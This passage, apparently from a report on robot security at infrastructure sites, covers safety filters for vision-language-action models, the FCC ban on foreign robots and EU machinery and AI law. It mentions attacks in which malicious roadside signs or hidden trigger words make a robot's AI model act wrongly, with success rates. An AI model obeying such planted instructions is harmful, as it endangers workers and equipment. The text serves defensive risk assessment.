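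A vision-language-action model produces no written plan to check, so the limit has to apply to the robot's movements. One method filters those movements using a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robot is from breaking a rule. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes such filters as fast and minimally invasive, and they need no change to the model.

Suppose a site forbids a robot's hand from coming within 0.5 metres of a live conductor. If *d* is the hand's distance from the conductor in metres, the function is *h* = *d*² − 0.5², which is positive outside the forbidden zone and zero at its edge. The filter lets *h* shrink no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value per second. If that multiple is 1, the hand can move straight towards the conductor at no more than *h*/(2*d*) metres per second.

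| Distance to the conductor | *h* | Highest speed towards it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.75 | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.24 | 0.17 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

The filter slows the hand and stops it at the edge of the zone, whatever movement the model outputs. If that movement is already slow enough, the filter doesn't alter it.

*ProbeAct* (2026) uses the same formula to help robots recover from failed grasps. It reports the main drawback, which is that a permanent zone for every minor error restricts the robot too much and lowers its success rate. *ProbeAct* also switches the filter off while the robot grasps and carries an object, because the robot has to touch things. That is reasonable for tidying a table, but on live electrical equipment it would remove the protection at the most dangerous moment.

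Better filters may reduce this drawback. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) improved both collision avoidance and task success over an earlier filter on a simulated benchmark. These filters are designed to prevent accidental collisions. They should also stop deliberate ones, since their formula doesn't depend on why the model generated a movement command, but a test with a malicious sign or a trigger word would be stronger evidence. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists other proposals for checking a plan before it starts or detecting failures as they happen.

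A filter that halts a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall, just as an emergency stop can. An intruder with root access can also delete any filter that runs on the robot's main computer, so the filter belongs on separate hardware, like the independent stop controller described earlier.

Burbano and colleagues propose defences against signs but do not test them. They doubt that ignoring all written text, or accepting orders only from approved people, would work outside highly constrained settings, because a vehicle on a public street may have to follow a flagger's handwritten sign. But a fenced substation is a constrained setting, where an inspection robot has to read nameplates and gauges but never needs to take orders from them. Its operator can let the model choose only from a fixed list of tasks and approved routes, turn off the voice interface, and use conventional sensors to decide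 whether the way is clear. These restrictions remove some of the flexibility that the buyer may have paid for.

### Assessing behaviour that has no patch

A security team usually finds weaknesses by checking the software versions on its network against published CVEs. This works for the coding error in the Unitree G1's chat service, which INCIBE lists with a CVE number and a score. It may find nothing for a robot that follows instructions written on signs, because reading signs is part of the model's intended function and there is no patch to install. The assessor has to start from what the model can make the robot do. A successful attack on a robot that can only walk an approved route and take pictures would probably mean a missed inspection round, but the same instruction could cut power to a town if the robot can also open a breaker.

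Test results apply only to the model tested. In the robot car experiment, attacks using a roadside sign succeeded 42% of the time against one model and 92% against the other. A robot whose model runs in the cloud could become this much more or less vulnerable overnight, without new firmware and perhaps without notice to the site. The contract should require the supplier to announce model changes and, if possible, let the site stay on a version it has tested. New training data, new standing instructions to the model or a new function for it to call are also reasons to repeat the assessment.

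Repeating the test means running the same set of trials again, and the set needs to be large. If a robot passes 100 trials without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At 200 decisions a day, that would be about six daily errors. Ordinary trials would also miss a hidden trigger, however many the site ran, so the site needs to check separately where the training data came from. Certifying learned behaviour is a harder problem, which the unfinished safety standards would have to address.

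An innocent error can look just like an attack. *RedVLA* (2026), which searched for dangerous behaviour under ordinary instructions, gives several examples. A robot told to open a drawer got stuck against another open drawer and kept applying a force of more than 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kg. A robot told to put a coffee pot on a lit stove put a flammable book there instead. Xu told Qiao that a quadruped ran into children at a Beijing exhibition in August 2025, but Qiao's report gives no cause.

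Suppose GPT-4o makes 100,000 decisions in which it should stop, and a malicious sign is present in 100 of them. Based on the robot car's figures, the signs would cause about 88 wrong decisions, and the model would make about 4,300 more without an attack. Attacks would account for only 2% of the wrong decisions, so staff who investigated the first few would probably find nothing suspicious and might stop looking.

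To tell the two apart, investigators need the camera images, the exact request, the model's plan and the model version from just before the event. An ordinary IT log records logins and network connections, so it would look normal after an attack that used a poster. But a site that keeps every image builds up an archive of pictures from inside its restricted rooms, which it has to protect.

None of these experiments took place at an infrastructure site, and most used images, simulators, wheeled robots or fixed arms. The only legged robots were Unitree's, in the RoboPAIR and DARKNAVY tests. Most of the language models are at least a generation old. The likelihood score for an attack using a sign or a trigger word is therefore close to a guess. This is a reason to spend first on measures that work however often the model is wrong, such as a short list of permitted functions and a speed limit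 enforced by separate hardware.

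## The United States ban on new foreign-made robots

An operator can limit a robot's speed or keep it away from people, but still depends on the maker for updates, spare parts and replacements. In the United States, that supply has become less certain. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The listing applies only to new models, and operators can keep using robots already in service, although the press usually calls it a robot ban.

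### How a radio regulator came to restrict robots

Most electronic devices emit radio energy, so they need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the US. Equipment on the Covered List can't get a new authorisation.

A 2019 law requires the FCC to add equipment to the list when Congress, a national security agency or a qualified interagency body finds that it poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC cannot add equipment on its own initiative. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), a body convened by the White House sent the FCC two such findings on 27 July, one on robots and one on power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

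The list originally named particular companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has also added whole categories of foreign-produced goods, starting with drones and consumer routers. The July list doesn't name Unitree, so the company's new robots are affected only because of where they are made.

### What counts as a foreign-produced robot

The law firm Morgan Lewis sets out the definition of an advanced robotic device in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). Such a device moves on the ground and works at a distance from its operator, following commands or sensor data. It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, software that controls functions such as movement or data collection, and a network connection capable of at least 200 kilobits per second. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.

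| Machine | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|
| Humanoid or quadruped with Wi-Fi | Yes |
| Industrial arm on a wheeled base | Probably, since it moves around |
| Industrial arm bolted to the floor | No, fixed industrial robots are excluded |
| Robot vacuum cleaner or lawn mower | Often, since the dock counts towards the weight |
| Drone | No, but foreign drones have their own entry on the list |

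A robot that fits the definition is restricted only if it is also "foreign-produced", meaning that it fails the test the US government uses to decide whether goods it buys are American. To pass, a robot generally has to be made in the US, with domestic components making up more than 65% of the total component cost. Parts of unknown origin generally count as foreign. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

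This test does not depend on who owns the maker, so a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio could pass it, while an American company that builds its robots in Mexico fails. The government generally waives the component test for commercial off-the-shelf goods. As Morgan Lewis notes, American manufacture still matters for those goods, but a standard robot made in the US from mostly Chinese motors and circuit boards might count as domestic.

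### The reasons the government gave

In its National Security Determination, the interagency body said that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security, and that the robots posed a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure and therefore to people's safety. The FCC quotes the body's warning that hostile actors could use the robots' data for surveillance or "to remotely commandeer the robots". According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), another reason for the ban was the increasing use of robots to monitor and guard critical infrastructure.

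The determination therefore covers physical control as well as data, unlike many IT assessments. Its most notable evidence, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), is an incident in which someone remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. The incident is good evidence that one weakness can expose a whole fleet. It is weaker evidence about industrial sites, where a firewall may block the connection, and it doesn't show that American robots are safer.

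### Old models, updates and exemptions

Models that the FCC authorised before 28 July can still be imported, sold and used, according to the FCC's fact sheet. The exemption covers every unit of an authorised model, so a company can buy more of the same robot next year. It doesn't cover new variants, which Morrison Foerster say need their own authorisation, or robots that were already in a warehouse in July but that the FCC had never authorised. A buyer should check the FCC identification number of the exact version on offer.

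Under rules the FCC adopted in October 2025, makers of equipment on the Covered List can no longer make minor changes to it without a new authorisation, even if the change is a software update that only repairs a security flaw. The FCC waived this rule for robots on the day it listed them. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows authorised robots to receive software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver covers security patches and updates that keep the robot working. An update that only adds an ability, such as a new AI model for opening cabinets, is harder to classify, and an operator who expects one should ask the maker whether the waiver covers it.

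The equivalent waiver for drones was due to end in January 2027, but in May 2026 the FCC's staff extended it to 2029 and said they would recommend that the commissioners consider making it permanent. An operator can reasonably expect a similar extension of the robot waiver but shouldn't base a ten-year plan on one.

A maker can also apply for a conditional approval, which exempts a robot or a class of robots from the list. Only the Department of War (the Defense Department) can grant one for robots, and applications close on 1 January 2028. The maker must disclose its owners, the origin of every component and the source of its software, and submit a dated plan for manufacturing in the US. This information is useful for assessing the supply chain, but the categories that Morgan Lewis lists don't include security test results, so an operator can learn little from a conditional approval about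 whether a stranger can take over the robot by Bluetooth.

The FCC granted its first approvals for robots on 9 September, to four Husqvarna lawn mowers, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). By late November it had announced exemptions for 71 companies, including makers of drones, routers and inverters as well as robots. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, reports that the companies had promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 jobs in return. A maker willing to move production to the US therefore has a realistic route into the market.

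### Intel's waiver

Operators of older robots may face the same problem as Intel. Its American chip factories use thousands of small wheeled robots to carry silicon wafers and supplies between machines, according to WinFuture's *Intel warnt* (2026). On 16 October, Intel told the FCC that it had used such robots for more than 20 years, knew of no proven American alternative, and would need years to replace them. It wasn't sure the ban covered them but asked for a waiver as a precaution.

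The FCC granted Intel a waiver six days later. It allows Intel to keep using, maintaining and modifying the listed vehicles for a year, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026). Hess (2026), in *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*, had reported that Intel was worried about losing equipment updates. The general waiver already allowed many software updates, so Intel's waiver matters mostly for hardware. It was the first to allow hardware changes to an already authorised robot, according to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

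The speed of the waiver is encouraging, but Intel is an unusual applicant. The FCC justified the waiver by the possible disruption to Intel's customers, and the government strongly wants chips made in America. A rural water company with six inspection robots would have a harder time showing that a disruption would have national consequences. The waiver's one-year term is also short, given that Intel says replacement would take several years.

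### The case for the ban

The best argument for restricting foreign robots is that the maker keeps some control over them after the sale. A security test can find a missing password check, but it can't rule out that the maker will send a harmful update two years later. If a government can compel the maker to do so, the maker's promises and past conduct offer limited protection. An intruder has to break into each robot or its cloud service, whereas the maker already has a trusted route to every robot that accepts its updates.

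Another argument for the ban is that it is easier to act early. In the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported acting before such dependencies become "deeply embedded in critical infrastructure". American phone companies had already installed a great deal of Huawei and ZTE equipment when the government decided it was unsafe, and Congress has since provided nearly $5 billion to replace it. American infrastructure sites still have few legged robots, so restricting them now is much cheaper than removing them later.

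Some of the ban's supporters also stand to gain from it. The FCC's collection includes praise from Boston Dynamics and from Standard Bots, an American robot maker whose chief executive, Evan Beard, welcomed protection from "foreign-subsidized robots". Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, calls the decision primarily a security measure but also welcomes the protected market it creates. A larger American robot industry could eventually improve security by giving operators more suppliers to choose from, but the prospect of one doesn't make any robot safer today.

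### The objections

When the FCC listed foreign drones in December 2025, China's foreign ministry accused the US of overstretching the concept of national security and discriminating against Chinese companies. The same complaint about robots is only partly convincing, because on paper the rule treats German and Chinese robots alike, although Morrison Foerster note that most people understand China to be the target. The effect on Chinese makers is serious either way. In *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*, Charlene Chen (2026) describes their concern that the US will block their future products.

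The breadth of the category is harder to defend. A lawn mower and a humanoid that patrols a substation face the same restriction, although the consequences of losing control of them are very different. Intel's uncertainty about its own vehicles suggests that even a company with a large legal staff can't easily tell what the definition covers. Law360's *FCC Nat'l Security Clampdown Draws Rare Industry Rebukes* reports that business groups, which generally like the FCC's deregulation, have objected to its import restrictions. The FCC has already had to revise the companion entry on inverters. In *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, the law firm Crowell & Moring explains that the entry now covers only inverters that interact with the utility grid, but includes those with wired connections.

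For a risk assessment, the most important objection to the ban is that a robot's country of production is a poor measure of its security, as the flaws in the American-made Vision 60 show. It also does not reliably show who controls the updates, because a factory in Ohio can install software written in Hangzhou. A rule based on who can sign and send firmware would better address the government's main concern, although it would be harder to enforce at a border than one based on factories and components.

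The exemption for old models also creates an incentive to buy less secure robots. A plant can still buy an authorised robot with a poor security record, but it can't buy the maker's improved successor without a conditional approval. If a foreign maker added the separate stop controller described earlier, the safer robot would probably be a new variant, and the FCC couldn't authorise it by default.

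The ban reduces the real risk of growing dependence on makers that a rival government could direct, but it does little about ordinary security flaws and nothing about the robots already on site. The FCC notes that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, encourages organisations to use the Covered List in their risk analysis. That is sensible if organisations treat a listing as a reason to ask about the supplier, but a robot's absence from the list isn't evidence that it is secure.

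### Where Congress stands

The FCC's decision stops a private power company from buying new foreign models but doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. Congress has been working to address that gap, mainly through the annual defence authorisation bill.

The House passed its version on 22 July 2026. Richard Chen (2026) reported the next day, in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, that it would ban the military from using Chinese robots. The Senate's Armed Services Committee had approved its own version in June. On 8 December, the committee released a text that negotiators had agreed on, which still needed final passage and the president's signature (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Provisions from one chamber often change or disappear in these negotiations, so the July reports may not match the final law.

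The American Security Robotics Act would stop federal agencies generally, not only the military, from buying or operating ground robots from companies linked to China and other adversaries. The negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions, some on subjects outside defence, such as forests and water projects. None carries the robotics act's name, but Congress also inserts smaller measures as individual sections, so the act's provisions could still be in the bill.

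Both measures could affect private substations through contracts, although neither is aimed at them. For example, a company that supplies power to a military base may have to accept the base's restrictions on equipment. Morgan Lewis advises companies to check whether their existing contracts restrict equipment on the Covered List.

### Parts, support and stranded fleets

When a laptop maker leaves the market, the IT department buys another brand and copies the files across. Replacing a robot takes much longer. The new machine needs its own maps, sensor mounts, safe states and operator training, and a site with strict safety rules may have to repeat its safety case. The FCC's decision makes it more likely that an operator will have to replace its robots at a time it didn't choose.

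Suppose a power company has twelve foreign quadrupeds of an authorised model and needs eight for its inspection rounds. Two a year wear out beyond repair. If the maker stops selling that model at the end of 2026, the company has ten robots left a year later, eight at the end of 2028 and six at the end of 2029. It runs out of spares just as the guaranteed period for updates ends. Buying four extra robots now would postpone the shortage by two years, but the company would have twelve robots running the same firmware after the guarantee ended.

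A replacement leg motor or battery doesn't seem to fall under the ban, because the FCC's definition describes a complete mobile machine. An identical part also leaves the authorised design unchanged. But if the original part goes out of production and the maker redesigns a circuit board around a new one, the general waiver doesn't apply, because it covers only software. The telecoms company AT&T had this problem with routers and needed a separate waiver for its suppliers' hardware changes (FCC, *AT&T Services, Inc. Petition for Expedited Waiver*, 2026). An operator should ask which parts the maker expects to discontinue and keep a stock of them.

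Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has also refused authorisation to some devices that contain processing components from companies named on the list, wherever the device was made. *Covered List Roundup* reports that the FCC barred two products over parts from a Huawei subsidiary and that no central list shows whose components are affected. An American robot could therefore lose access to the market because of a chip that its buyer does not know it contains.

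An operator can also lose access to additional robots or cloud services while its existing robots still work. Under the October 2025 rules, the FCC can prohibit further imports and sales of equipment it has already authorised, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components to the Covered List*. Even without a government order, the maker may decide that a market closed to its new products isn't worth supporting and shut down the cloud service its American customers use. An operator can test its dependence on that service by disconnecting one robot from it for a week and seeing which functions stop.

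These risks belong in the assessment before purchase, with a date for each one. The most useful entries are the model's authorisation date, the date the maker's promised security updates end, the number of robots the site can lose before it misses inspections, and how long it would take to switch to a different model. If replacement takes 18 months and guaranteed updates end in January 2029, the company has to choose a successor by July 2027. A short contract or a rental may be worth a higher price, provided the robots' owner can't withdraw them at a week's notice.

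### What grid rules ask about a robot on site

The FCC's rules govern which robots can enter the market, but not how power companies use them. That use falls mostly under the mandatory standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes for the high-voltage grid. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards cover cybersecurity and some physical security, but they don't apply to water companies, factories or most local distribution lines.

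The main cybersecurity rules apply to a device if it counts as a critical cyber asset of the grid, which means that its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment the grid needs to run reliably. The operator can't discount that harm because it has spare equipment. This test is better than asking how much a stolen device's data is worth, because it includes misuse and starts from a physical effect.

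An inspection quadruped would probably fall outside NERC's definition if the assessor considers only what happens when it stops working, because a missed photograph rarely threatens the grid within 15 minutes. If misused, however, a robot that can open a cabinet and throw a breaker could plainly cause harm that quickly, and a heavy quadruped without an arm might do so by falling against the wrong equipment. The definition can be read to cover such robots, but it was written with control computers in mind, and a company used to classifying relays and servers could easily miss that reading.

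If a robot counts as a regulated asset and the site is important enough, the company has to check for security patches at least every 35 days, control remote access and assess the supplier's risks before buying. Other robots can still fall under many of the same rules if they are connected to the protected control network. Keeping a robot on a separate network avoids this and is usually good security practice, but it can leave the robot with very few mandatory controls even though it carries a camera past the site's most sensitive equipment.

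The physical security rules have a similar gap. At protected control centres and substations, companies must escort visitors who lack permission to be there alone. This rule concerns people who enter in person, so it doesn't clearly apply to a technician who looks through the robot's cameras from another continent. NERC also requires owners of the most critical substations to assess the threat of physical attack. A hijacked robot already inside the fence fits naturally into that assessment, although the standard doesn't mention one.

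The test for nuclear plants is broader, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires them to protect digital systems that support safety, security or emergency preparedness. A robot that patrols the fence for the guards would probably count as a security system, even if losing it would never affect the electricity supply.

Federal guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) addresses the problems of an AI-controlled robot more directly, but it is voluntary. CISA and agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. They advise operators to ask whether a job needs AI, demand information from suppliers about the AI in their products, keep people in charge of important decisions and plan for the AI's failure. They also warn against letting large language models make safety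 decisions. That warning supports keeping a robot's speed limit and stop controller separate from the model that interprets instructions.

The guidance mainly concerns AI that analyses or controls an industrial process. It recommends ways to send data out of a control network without leaving a permanent route back in, which works well for software that predicts when a pump will fail. A robot has a security advantage because its camera can read the pump's gauges without any connection to that network. But an intruder who controls the robot could walk it to the equipment, a route that no network diagram would show. A power company could mark the robot's walking routes on the same plan as its network zones and assess, at each point, what the robot could touch, see or block within 15 minutes.

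## European machinery and product-security law

Suppose a power company in the European Union orders a Chinese humanoid to open cabinets and read meters in a substation where technicians also work. A German importer delivers it in March 2027. Unlike the FCC's ban, the European laws that matter most here apply regardless of where the robot was made. The Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act put duties on the maker, the NIS2 Directive puts duties on the power company, and the AI Act can affect both.

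Lawmakers have moved some of the dates, and this robot arrives in the middle of the changeover.

| Rules | Apply from | Do they cover this robot? |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | October 2024, once written into national law | Yes, through the power company |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Yes |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Yes |
| AI Act, high-risk uses in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
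| Cyber Resilience Act, design and updates | 11 December 2027 | Only if someone substantially modifies it after that date |
| New AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 | Probably not, but the Commission has yet to write them |

### Which robots the Machinery Regulation covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (the Machinery Regulation) replaces a directive from 2006. Its first published version gave a starting date of 14 January 2027, which some guides may still repeat. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety software company, officials had miscalculated several dates and corrected them within a week.

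The date applies to each robot separately, whereas the FCC's exemption covers every unit of an old model. If the importer had sold this humanoid to a European dealer in December 2026, the old directive would govern it. That directive required control systems to withstand external influences but didn't mention malicious ones. A buyer should therefore check that the maker's declaration of conformity names the new regulation.

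The regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police use, or for research and temporary use in laboratories. A power company that buys a research version of a humanoid because it is cheaper should ask whether the maker has certified it as machinery.

### What the maker has to build in

The safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation include "protection against corruption", which covers tampering. Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The robot must also be able to show which safety software it is running, and must record evidence of any change to its software or settings.

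Where the risks justify it, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Remote-controlled machines may respond only to signals from the intended control units. Using one control position must lock out the others, except for stop controls.

Several of the published flaws would be hard to reconcile with these rules. UniPwn let a stranger's Bluetooth device take full control of a robot. The Vision 60, if Ghost Robotics sold it as a civilian machine, would fail the rule on control positions, because an intruder could join a session while the real operator was working. The rules may not cover the G1's telemetry. In its introduction, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) limits the maker's duty to measures that protect the product's safety and leaves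 other security problems to other laws. A robot that secretly films a control room may therefore comply if it doesn't endanger anyone.

The rules on stopping can work for a humanoid. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements, so a maker can design one that makes the robot sit down before cutting the power. The stability rule is harder to meet because it requires a machine to be stable enough not to fall over during any action, which no maker of a two-legged robot can promise. If current technology cannot meet a requirement, the regulation lets the maker come as close as possible, but nobody has yet tested how close a humanoid has to come.

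A remote-controlled machine must also stop automatically and immediately if it receives no valid signal for a set time. An intruder with a radio jammer could use this to halt a humanoid on a staircase. The maker must ensure that losing the connection doesn't create a hazard, so the automatic stop needs to be designed as carefully as the emergency stop button.

The maker must enable a log of interventions and safety-software versions that lasts five years. For systems with self-evolving behaviour, data on safety decisions must last one year. Both records exist solely to prove compliance when a national authority asks, and these rules give the robot's owner no right to see them. A power company that might need to investigate why its humanoid unexpectedly raised an arm should write that right into the purchase contract. It should also ask where the log is stored, since an intruder with root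 access might erase one kept on the robot's main computer.

### When an outside body must assess the robot

Makers assess most machines themselves. They carry out a risk assessment, compile a technical file, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that a notified body, a government-approved testing organisation, must take part if the machine belongs to one of six categories in Part A of Annex I. Part A includes vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated nail guns but not humanoids. A humanoid needs outside assessment only if it contains a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function.

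Even then, the outside body examines only that system, not the whole robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The legs, the battery and the Bluetooth radio remain the maker's responsibility.

The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term means a system that keeps learning while it works, which most robots' models don't do because the maker freezes them after training. On a broader reading, it covers any safety function developed through machine learning, since no engineer wrote its rules by hand. EUROGIP's *Machine safety* (2025) reports that a French industry guide clarifies the term, but the European Commission's guide, which will not be legally binding, has not yet settled its meaning. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery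 Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October 2026 the editors of the Commission's guide still disagreed about the draft on AI safety functions.

The term "safety function" covers only functions that carry out a protective measure, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. A learned program that keeps a humanoid upright is meant to make it walk, so a maker can argue that the program isn't a safety function, even though its failure could make the 70 kg robot fall on somebody. An outside assessor may therefore never examine the learned program most likely to injure a technician. The maker still has to address falls in its own risk assessment.

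This rule gives makers a good reason to keep machine learning out of protective functions and use a conventional safety scanner instead, but also a reason to describe a protective function as a convenience. The Commission could close the gap by adding humanoids to Part A. It would have to find that they pose a serious inherent risk and meet one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. Humanoids probably meet both of those conditions today. But the Commission must also consider at least four years of accident data, and little such data can exist for machines that have only just left the laboratory.

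### What a deliberate attack counts as

A machinery risk assessment identifies hazards, then combines the probability and severity of the injury each could cause. The assessor must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but this term refers to predictable human behaviour, such as a technician hanging a tool bag on the robot's arm, and doesn't describe an attacker's actions well.

Under the regulation, an attack is an external influence on the control system and therefore another possible cause of a hazardous situation. A manufacturer should check whether someone could deliberately cause each injury on its existing list, and doesn't need a separate list for attacks.

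The probabilities differ, however. Suppose a humanoid falls by accident once in 10,000 working hours, and somebody is within reach 5% of the time. It would then fall near a person about once in 200,000 hours. An intruder who watches through the robot's camera can wait until somebody is there, so the 5% no longer reduces the risk. One hijacking could be as dangerous as 20 accidental falls. An assessor who reuses the accident calculation for attacks would underestimate the risk, even with a perfect estimate of how often hijackings occur.

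Much depends on which attacks are "reasonably foreseeable", but the regulation does not define the term for attacks. An attack with published code is surely foreseeable, and so is the general possibility that a stranger will try to connect to the robot over Bluetooth. It is harder to say whether a maker should have foreseen a particular flaw that nobody had found. The Machinery Expert Group endorsed the Commission guide's chapter on these requirements on 5 November 2026, but IBF Solutions notes that minor changes are still possible.

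The rule on malicious attempts is limited to those by "third parties". The maker is not obviously a third party to its own robot, so the rule may not cover the harmful updates that worry the American government. The rule against tampering hardly applies to a poster with an instruction to walk on, because the poster corrupts no software, but the poster could still count as a malicious attempt that leads to a hazardous situation.

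### Updates and reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Machinery Regulation mainly concerns the robot's condition when the maker first sells it. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in October 2024, adds duties for the years after the sale. It covers almost any product with software and a data connection, including a cloud service that the product needs for one of its functions. Laflamme could unlock other people's G1s because such a service did not check ownership.

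From 11 December 2027, makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. They must protect data, collect no more than the product needs, and fix flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Security updates must generally be free and, where technically feasible, separate from updates that add features. That separation would let a power company fix a Bluetooth flaw without also installing a new AI model. Robots aren't on the act's lists of products that need stricter checks, so the maker can usually certify its own compliance here as well.

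The humanoid delivered in March 2027 arrives nine months before these duties apply. Cybersecurity rules for internet-connected radio equipment have applied since August 2025, but they cover network harm, personal data protection and fraud, not injuries. The power company could ask the maker to commit by contract to the act's requirements, especially the five years of updates. A maker that plans to keep selling in Europe has to prepare for these requirements anyway.

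The act's reporting duties are already in force and cover products sold earlier. A maker that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its robot must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The timetable for severe security incidents is similar, but allows a month for the final report. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission, so the duty does not cover most weaknesses. UniPwn and UniBLEed were demonstrations by researchers, so on the published evidence the maker would probably have had nothing to report.

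A security update can also change how a robot moves, for example by delaying the signal that stops an arm. The Machinery Regulation requires the maker to include in its risk assessment any software updates it already plans when it sells the robot. The power company should ask the maker which safety tests it repeats before each release, and should try each update on one robot, behind a barrier, before installing it on the rest.

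### The power company's duties under NIS2

NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, which many countries failed to pass by the October 2024 deadline. It covers energy companies above a certain size and generally treats the large ones as "essential entities", which are supervised most closely. The management of a covered company must approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training.

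These measures must protect the company's network and information systems, a term broad enough to include a robot. They cover risk analysis, incident handling, backup arrangements, access control, staff training and supply-chain security. The company must consider the vulnerabilities specific to each direct supplier and the overall quality of that supplier's security practices. For this it needs evidence such as the dates on which Unitree received warnings and released fixes. A CE mark alone would be a poor substitute, since the maker may have assessed its own product.

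The company must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to other people. A hijacked humanoid that stopped a metre from a technician could qualify even though it hurt nobody. An intruder who watched the substation through the robot's cameras for a month might not qualify, unless the company recognised that the images could help someone plan an attack.

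If the same attack exploits a flaw in the robot, the maker has its own 24-hour reporting deadline, but it may not know about the attack unless the power company tells it. The contract should therefore require each side to inform the other immediately.

### When the robot's AI counts as high-risk

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs outside assessment. Whether a humanoid needs outside assessment depends on the unresolved meaning of "self-evolving". An AI system can also be high-risk because of its use, for example as a safety component in the supply of electricity.

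*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for AI in critical infrastructure and other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Besides delaying deadlines, the Omnibus changed how AI in machinery is regulated. Makers had faced two overlapping sets of duties, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The Commission must now write AI requirements equivalent to the AI Act's into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time. A single rulebook should be easier for robot makers to follow, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the effect depends on rules the Commission has not yet adopted.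 The AI Act requires protection against poisoned training data and manipulated inputs, so the new rules could address the trigger words and printed signs that researchers have used against robots, but only for AI that counts as high-risk.

As adopted, the AI Act's machinery exemption removes most of the act's duties from AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine, but not from AI that is high-risk because of its use in critical infrastructure. A humanoid that patrols for gas leaks to protect staff could therefore still fall directly under the act. A Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the exemption more broadly, with machinery exempt from direct application of the act.

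Whether the meter-reading humanoid would do so is less clear. The European Union's definition of a safety component now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Components meant only for automation or convenience don't meet that test, but the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property. A model that decides which cabinet the robot opens next to live equipment might therefore qualify. The power company should get the maker's answer and reasoning in writing.

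Either way, the humanoid delivered in March 2027 has a grace period. A maker that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk AI system before the rules begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them until the design changes significantly. Like the FCC's exemption, this gives makers an incentive to leave old designs unchanged. The company already has one AI duty, to support its staff's understanding of the AI they use. The Omnibus softened this duty so that companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

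### Who must do what

| Task | Maker | Power company |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent injuries, including those from attacks | Design and assess the robot under the Machinery Regulation | Protect staff under national workplace-safety law |
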